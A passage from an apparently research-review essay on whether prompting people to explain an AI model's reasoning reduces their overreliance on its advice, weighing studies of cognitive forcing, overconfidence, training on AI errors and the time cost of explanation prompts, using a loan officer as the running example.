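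The researchers also tested whether forcing helps everyone. They measured people's *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys mental effort, and divided them into a higher and a lower half. Overreliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57% in the higher half. It fell from 50% to 37% in the lower half, which wasn't significant. On the full task, only the higher half made significantly more correct choices when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who like to think hard, and might widen the gap between them and others.

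That conclusion is plausible but less certain than it sounds. Both halves got better at choosing the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in one and from 9% to 26% in the other. The paper analyzed each half separately and doesn't report a test of whether one benefited more than the other. The people who enjoy effort also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, while the others rated both about the same.

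None of these designs asked people how the AI had reached its suggestion. A lender who has to wait 30 seconds can think about something else. Writing an explanation would keep her attention on the model, but it could also distract her from the borrower, whom she needs to judge to tell whether the model is wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues raise a related concern about tests of understanding. Asking people to predict an AI's output forces them to pay attention to the AI, but when they have a decision to make, they concentrate on the decision and give the AI's reasons less thought. The lender might therefore predict the loan model's scores well during a training exercise and ignore what she learned when she starts lending.

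The experiment with meals recorded only people's choices, not what they do when they doubt an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded this earlier step. People saw an AI's verdict on whether a claim was true, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Those who chose research could say that the AI was wrong or that they needed more information. This separates people who distrust an answer from people who are unsure, though someone who chooses research may still not do it well.

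### Overrating one's own skill

If the lender overrates her understanding of the model and finds its approach sensible, she may follow it too readily. She could also overrate her own skill at judging borrowers, which may lead her to reject good advice.

An explanation prompt that corrected only the first mistake could make the second one worse. After failing to explain the model, a lender who overrates her own skill might decide to stop relying on a system she doesn't understand and go back to trusting her instincts.

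*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied people's tendency to overrate their own skill. In the experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with four possible answers. In one question, a doctor concludes from low sales of ulcer medicine that a country has few ulcers, and people had to choose which further fact would strengthen the argument. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. The AI was right on four out of six questions. After six questions, people estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

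People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score accurately. The overestimators also got fewer questions right (45% against 61%). He et al. conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI.

But some of this link could come from how they sorted people. Since the AI was usually right, people who ignored it tended to score lower. Someone who guesses that she got four right counts as accurate if she followed the AI and got four, but as overrating herself if she ignored it and got two, even though she is equally confident in both cases. A skill rating taken before the first question would have avoided this problem.

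The people who overrated themselves often rejected advice they needed, but they also often accepted wrong advice. When they had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept theirs only 27% of the time, so they didn't simply trust their own answers too much.

Half of the participants then took a short tutorial. They answered four questions, saw the correct answers and read an explanation of each mistake they had made. The AI was wrong on two of the four. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate. Among the 87 people whose first estimate had been wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The table shows how the same people did before and after the tutorial.

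| Measure | Had underrated themselves (37 people) | Had overrated themselves (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Switched when only the AI was right | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept their answer when only they were right | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

People who had overrated themselves improved on every measure, but none of the improvements was significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. People who had underrated themselves became clearly worse. *Knowing About Knowing* suggests that the tutorial may have persuaded some of them that they were better than the AI, or that they may have lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. Average trust in the AI didn't change, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but that average also includes people who overrated themselves.

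Regression to the mean could explain much of the table even if the tutorial had no effect. People who scored better than they expected had often been lucky, so their scores would tend to fall on the next six questions, while people who scored worse than they expected would tend to improve. The before-and-after comparison included only people who took the tutorial, so it can't separate the tutorial's effect from regression to the mean. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the later questions. They think the benefits for one group cancelled out the harm to the other, but the tutorial may instead have had little effect on either group.

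The paper also reports that people whose self-assessment fell more improved more, with a correlation as strong as −0.77 among those who had overrated themselves. This is weaker evidence than it seems that correcting overconfidence improves decisions, because the researchers calculated self-assessment by subtracting a person's real score from her estimate. A person who scores higher on the second set and gives the same estimate will automatically appear to have become more modest.

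*Knowing (Not) to Know*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports a case in which learning about a model lowered people's confidence in their own skill. The researchers asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of apartments, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. Before making their predictions, agents decided for each of four apartments whether to rely on themselves or hand the prediction to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Half of the agents first saw charts of how features such as living space and year of construction generally affected the AI's predictions.

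Agents who hadn't seen the charts expected to get 54.2% of prices right but got 10.8%. Those who had seen them expected 43.7% but got 14.4%. The charts reduced the agents' overconfidence from about 43 to 29 percentage points. About three quarters of the drop came from lower expectations and the rest from slightly higher accuracy, which could have been chance. The agents' beliefs about the AI's accuracy didn't change significantly either.

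According to the abstract, agents who saw the charts handed over more predictions and were better at choosing when to do so. A second experiment, with 200 people who work in finance and insurance, used loans between private individuals. The effects appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from people's own. The paper gives the example of a loan officer who notices that the AI puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this unimportant, so she begins to wonder whether she judges new clients well and lets the AI handle them.

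A prompt could use this by asking the lender to explain how the model's treatment of dependents differs from her own. Nobody in these experiments had to write an explanation, so it isn't clear that writing one would work as well as seeing the charts. A surprising rule can also be a bad one. If the model has learned a chance pattern in its data, a lender who doubts herself because the model disagrees with her will accept its wrong advice.

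The agents' greater willingness to use the AI is also weak evidence of how well people judge individual cases. Their own predictions were right only 11% to 14% of the time, so if the AI was clearly better, they would probably have gained even by handing over apartments at random. *Knowing (Not) to Know* distinguishes accurate overall confidence from knowing which individual judgements to trust. A loan officer may correctly believe that she is right about two out of three applicants, yet be most confident about the one she gets wrong. Her overall confidence is accurate, but she can't use it to decide which application to hand over. The first experiment's figures on overconfidence measure only overall confidence, not whether people can tell which of their judgements are weak.

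### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Training people on cases where the AI is wrong might teach them which advice to doubt. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI labelled each review real or fake and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. On the two scored sets of ten reviews, the AI was right 80% of the time.

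Between the two sets, most participants "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. For each review, they used a scale from deceptive to genuine to correct any highlights they thought were wrong, and judged whether the AI's verdict was right. They then saw whether the verdict was right and which corrections they had missed. The researchers hoped this would teach people that both the advice and the highlights can be unreliable, and help them tell when.

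The training is closer to an explanation prompt than waiting or clicking a button is, because people had to work through the reasons behind the AI's verdict one word at a time. But the researchers had created the correct highlights themselves, following guidelines for spotting fake reviews, so people were learning which words should have mattered rather than what the model does.

The training didn't help. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy were no better afterwards, and their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They changed their answer to match the AI in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. They switched less often when they had been wrong and the AI right (30%, down from 38%), and kept their answer slightly less often when they had been right and the AI wrong (61%, down from 64%). Of these changes, only the fall in accuracy was clearly significant.

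One likely reason is that the AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but only two in ten of the others. The researchers did this to make people more critical and to avoid revealing the AI's real accuracy. People already underestimated the AI, believing on average that it had been right about six times in ten when it had been right eight times. The tutorial with the logic questions had the same weakness, as the AI was wrong on half of the practice questions and a third of the others.

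A lending website could easily repeat this mistake. The cases that best test the lender's explanation are often those where the model does something odd, so a series of good exercises would make the model seem less accurate than it is. Chromik and colleagues' participants also saw samples in which half of the model's predictions were wrong. If the website used odd cases, it would need to tell the lender how rare they are, or mix them with ordinary ones in realistic proportions.

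The order of the exercises may also matter. Among people who began with the AI's worst cases, the share of disagreements in which they switched to its answer fell from 39% to 29%. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression is hard to undo, but they found no significant difference between the orders they tried. The study took an average of 51 minutes, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

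In three of these experiments, people would have done better by following the AI every time. With the forcing designs, they chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time, while the AI identified it 75% of the time. They averaged 57% on the logic questions, compared with the AI's 67%, and 64% on the hotel reviews, compared with its 80%. People who are less accurate than the AI can still improve on its results, but only if they know which of its answers to replace. If they don't, doubting it more will usually make their results worse.

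These experiments were also brief, and the systems were unfamiliar to the participants. de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and reflection prompts within a single session. Someone who uses a loan model for a year finds out which borrowers repay, and can compare those outcomes with the model's scores and with her own explanations of the scores. That might teach her what to doubt, although she will never learn whether the people she turned down would have repaid.

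## What explanation prompts cost in time and effort

An explanation prompt takes users time and mental effort. It may also annoy some of them enough that they quit, or make them so doubtful that they reject good advice. A prompt can be a small burden in one of these ways and a large one in another. In the 100-case example, a user who doubted all advice more made 12 more mistakes, and a five-second question could in principle cause that doubt, just as a ten-minute one could.

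### How long explaining takes

In Chromik and colleagues' study, unsupervised participants spent an average of 6.7 minutes writing about the loan model, almost a quarter of the 28.5 minutes the whole study took them. Explaining a single decision should take less time than explaining the whole model, and a study of calculus gives a rough idea of how much less.

In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 people an hour to practise calculus problems online. After solving each problem, some wrote a sentence or two explaining the answer. An AI model marked the explanation and suggested improvements, and after two failed attempts it showed them a correct one. Others picked the right explanation from a list of three, and the rest went straight to the next problem.

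People who wrote explanations finished 16.9 problems on average, compared with 43.8 for those who picked from a list and 58.9 for those who explained nothing. Writing and revising therefore added about two and a half minutes to each problem, and picking from a list added about 20 seconds.

People who wrote explanations worked through far fewer problems than people who explained nothing, yet both groups' test scores rose by about 9 points. The writers also gave better explanations on new problems that didn't contain enough information for an answer. That skill would help the lender, whose coloured table doesn't show how the facts combine. But the writers weren't reliably better at choosing "not enough information" as the answer, and only they had received feedback on their explanations.

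The comparison with extra maths problems that Bisra describes comes from *Is self-explanation worth the time?* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012). Children who solved six problems and explained right and wrong answers to them took 14.3 minutes. Children who only solved the six problems took 6.3 minutes, and those who solved twelve took 12 minutes. The children who explained did only slightly better than those who solved twelve, and only on some parts of the tests.

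A fair test of an explanation prompt would also have a comparison group spend the same amount of time on another useful task. The lender, for example, could spend the 6.7 minutes reading a borrower's application more closely, which might improve her decision more than writing about the model would.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they expect to gain. If they are right, overreliance is often a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one.

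Five experiments tested this by asking people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so these people could check a suggestion by following the route. The table shows the results of the first four experiments.

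| Change | Mazes | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Harder maze, with only a suggested exit | Medium instead of small | Rose |
| Highlighted route added | Small or medium | No reliable change |
| Highlighted route added | Large | Fell |
| Route described in words instead of highlighted | Medium or large | Rose |
| Route turned blue after crossing a wall | Large | Fell to zero |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer | Large | Fell |

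The highlighted route helped in large mazes because following it was much easier than searching for the exit. In small mazes, people could find the exit about as easily without it. Directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them step by step and relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who got no explanation. The blue line made mistakes obvious, though only 15 people saw it.

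In the fifth experiment, people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also saw the route. They gave up about 17 more credits to see a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. This fits the account, although 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

Mazes are a favourable case because the highlighted route shows whether the answer is right, whereas a feature attribution shows only what influenced the model. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is correct. The lender can read every coloured cell correctly and still not know whether the borrower will repay.

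An explanation prompt doesn't automatically make checking easier. Suppose a lender can follow a loan model's score in no time or check it in three minutes. If she has to spend two minutes explaining the model's reasoning before every decision, both options take two minutes longer, and checking still takes three minutes more than following. The prompt would encourage her to check only if it made checking quicker, perhaps by showing her which detail to look at, or made her expect more mistakes.

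The choice that triggers the prompt also matters. If the website asked for an explanation only when the lender accepted a recommendation, she could avoid writing by rejecting the recommendation without checking it. If it asked only when she rejected a recommendation, she would have another reason to follow the model.

Evidence on mental effort from related designs is mixed. Users found cognitive forcing more complex, but explaining back to a chatbot didn't reliably increase workload.

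### Reflecting without writing

Users may not have to write anything to correct an inflated view of their understanding. Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016), in *Reflecting on explanatory ability*, asked people to think briefly about how well they could explain something, just before they rated their understanding of it. Across nine experiments, this took about a twentieth of the time needed to generate a full explanation and reduced overestimation nearly as much, but only for complex objects.

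Jarrett (2016), in *Most of us are overconfident about how much we understand things*, reports that participants were instructed to consider whether they could explain the object to an expert step by step, with causal connections and no gaps. People who were told only to reflect on their understanding lowered their ratings much less. The instruction also worked less well without the part about causally connected steps.

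Five seconds of reflection worked as well as 20, which suggests that people weren't silently composing an explanation. Johnson and colleagues think people quickly judged how complicated the object was. This would explain why reflection had less effect for simple objects. That smaller effect also makes it less likely that people just became more cautious about everything.

A model with 100 decision trees is complicated, but the lender sees only a table of numbers that add up. If she judges the model by this table, she may decide it is simple and keep her high rating. Showing her some of the trees first might help. Zemla and Corral report in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that people who saw the internal parts of a device rated their understanding lower than people who saw it from the outside. In a second experiment, people who answered true-or-false questions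 about how devices work rated their understanding lower than people who answered questions about how to use them, although no one was told which of their answers were right.

No published experiment seems to have used Johnson and colleagues' instruction to ask people about an AI model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people had to reflect for at least 15 seconds on whether the explanations they had seen had changed their understanding of the AI or their trust in it. They then wrote their answers, half of which were 105 characters or fewer, about one short sentence. The study didn't test the effect of reflection, because everyone got the same question and it didn't ask whether they could explain the AI.

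Reflection also leaves no explanation for anyone to check. If the lender wrongly believes that having dependents always lowers a borrower's risk, she may think for five seconds, find no gap in her reasoning and feel that she is right.

### The price of a better decision

Suppose a prompt raised the lender's correct decisions from 76 to 82 out of 100, as in the earlier example where a user grew more doubtful only of wrong advice. No experiment has shown that explaining a model produces this gain. If she wrote for 6.7 minutes before each of the 100 decisions, she would spend about 11 hours writing, or nearly two hours for each additional correct decision. The table compares this with shorter tasks, using times from the calculus study and the experiments on reflection.

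| Task before each decision | Time per decision | Time for 100 decisions | Time per extra correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write about the whole model | 6.7 minutes | 11 hours | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Write about one answer and revise it | 2.5 minutes | 4 hours | 42 minutes |
| Pick an explanation from a list | 21 seconds | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reflect without writing | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 1 minute 23 seconds |

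The last column is calculated as if every task adds six correct decisions, but shorter tasks may well add fewer. Even if picking from a list added only one, it would take less time per extra correct decision than either kind of writing.

Writing an explanation that changes people's view of their own understanding may take longer than 6.7 minutes. That figure comes from the group whose ratings of their understanding barely fell after writing. The supervised participants, whose ratings did fall, wrote for 10.9 minutes on average. At that pace, 100 explanations would take about 18 hours, or three hours for each additional correct decision.

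Even so, spending two or three hours may be worthwhile if it prevents a serious mistake. Chromik and colleagues paid their unsupervised participants about £7 an hour, so an hour and 52 minutes of their time would cost about £13. A lender's time may be worth several times that, but she could lose more than that on one default. Someone using a chatbot to choose a film would have much less to gain.

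If the lender explained the model only once, before her first decision, the explanation would take about a minute for each of the same six extra correct decisions, provided the benefit lasted through all 100 decisions. Wilson found that students still rated their understanding of household devices lower after a week, but this doesn't show that better decisions would last as long.

### When to ask

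Studies that compare different times for asking are hard to find, so the case for each rests mostly on related findings.

A prompt at first use takes little time and effort in total, but the lender has seen too few cases to say much about the model. She might also just lose confidence in general, as Meyers and colleagues found, without identifying a particular gap to investigate. If the prompt appeared after she had seen 20 or 30 borrowers, she could compare her explanation with cases she remembered.

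The website could instead ask for explanations at random, say before one decision in ten. At two and a half minutes each, the prompts would take 25 minutes per 100 decisions. The lender wouldn't know when to expect one, so she might pay more attention throughout. But the loan model is right about 83% of the time, so at around eight of every ten prompts she would be stopping to think about a correct prediction.

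Prompting users after an error gives them something specific to explain. But in lending, errors can take months to appear, and a single default doesn't show that the model was wrong. If the model gives many borrowers a 20% risk of default and one in five defaults, its estimates are accurate. Prompts that appear only after errors may also make the model seem worse than it is, as He and colleagues' practice reviews may have done.

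Asking for explanations only when the stakes are high would save time by skipping the decisions where there is least to gain. For example, explaining the scores of only the five largest loans out of 100 would take about 12 minutes. But the prompt might add less than expected, because people may already check more carefully when more depends on the answer. They did so in the mazes when they could earn 50 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to serious decisions.

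The prompt could also appear only when the user and the AI disagree. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. The vast majority didn't read every explanation in detail, yet the share of correct choices rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. The researchers wonder whether people read closely only when they expect to learn something new, such as when the AI disagrees with them. If so, the lender might try harder to explain a score that contradicts her own estimate. But she would need to make an estimate first, and the prompt would never appear when she and the model made the same mistake.

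### Quitting, tiring and getting an AI to answer

Some users will quit rather than explain. In a pilot study for *The Paradox of Explaining*, people learned about a topic, and the researchers then asked some of them to explain it in writing to someone else. In the explanation group 94 people quit, compared with 18 in the control group. Later studies began with a short writing task to screen people. In the next pilot, 10 people quit in the explanation group and 2 in the control group, and in a later study 8 and 7 did. A company can't screen its customers this way, so the first pilot may be the better guide to what would happen in a product.

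Only 8 of the 116 people who began Chromik and colleagues' unsupervised study did not finish it. But participants were paid for finishing, and no group could skip the writing.

People who feel they know little are especially reluctant to explain. In another experiment in *The Paradox of Explaining*, participants ranked three activities: explaining what they had learned, rewatching part of a video while taking notes, and writing about their favourite season. Explaining came first for 41% of those who felt they knew a lot, but for only 11% of those who felt they knew little, 46% of whom ranked writing about their favourite season first.

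Repeating the prompts could be a problem because a lender who feels less knowledgeable after her first attempt, as intended, may be less willing to try again. If the prompts were optional, the users who answered most often might be those who had not yet noticed any gaps in their understanding.

Users who keep answering prompts may also put in less effort over time. The nearest evidence comes from a study in which people read explanations rather than wrote them. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), participants judged whether an AI had correctly turned questions into database queries. Those who saw the least or the most detailed explanations spent less time on each question as the study went on. The researchers suspect that these participants stopped engaging with the explanations, but practice may simply have made them faster. A study of repeated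 prompts could test whether people's explanations become shorter and vaguer, and whether their decisions get worse at the same time.

Users can also have another AI write the explanation. Chromik and colleagues excluded one of the 108 people who completed their unsupervised study because a bot had probably written that person's text. The study came out before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how many people would do this now. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a user who sees no benefit in explaining has good reason to take this shortcut. The website would receive a fluent explanation within seconds, but the user would miss the chance to notice what she couldn't explain.

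Asking the lender for a prediction would make it less attractive to use a chatbot as a shortcut, because she would have to enter only one number, and a chatbot without access to the loan model would have to guess too. Silent reflection involves no text to copy, but she can skip it just as easily by looking away for five seconds.
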